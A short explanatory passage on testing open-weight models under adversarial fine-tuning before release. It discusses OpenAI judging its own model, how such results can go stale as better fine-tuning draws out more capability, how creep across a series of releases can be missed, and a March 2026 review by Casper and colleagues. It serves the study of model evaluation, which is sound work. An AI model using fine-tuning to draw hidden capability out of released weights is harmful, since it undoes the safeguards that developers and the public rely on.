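This kind of test doesn't make a model safer, but it informs the decision to release the weights, which a developer can't reverse. Its result can go out of date, because better training methods may later draw more out of the same weights, and OpenAI was judging its own model by the standards of that summer. Comparing a model with existing open-weight models can also miss a gradual increase, since each release in a series could add only a little while together they add a great deal. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it under adversarial fine-tuning before release.
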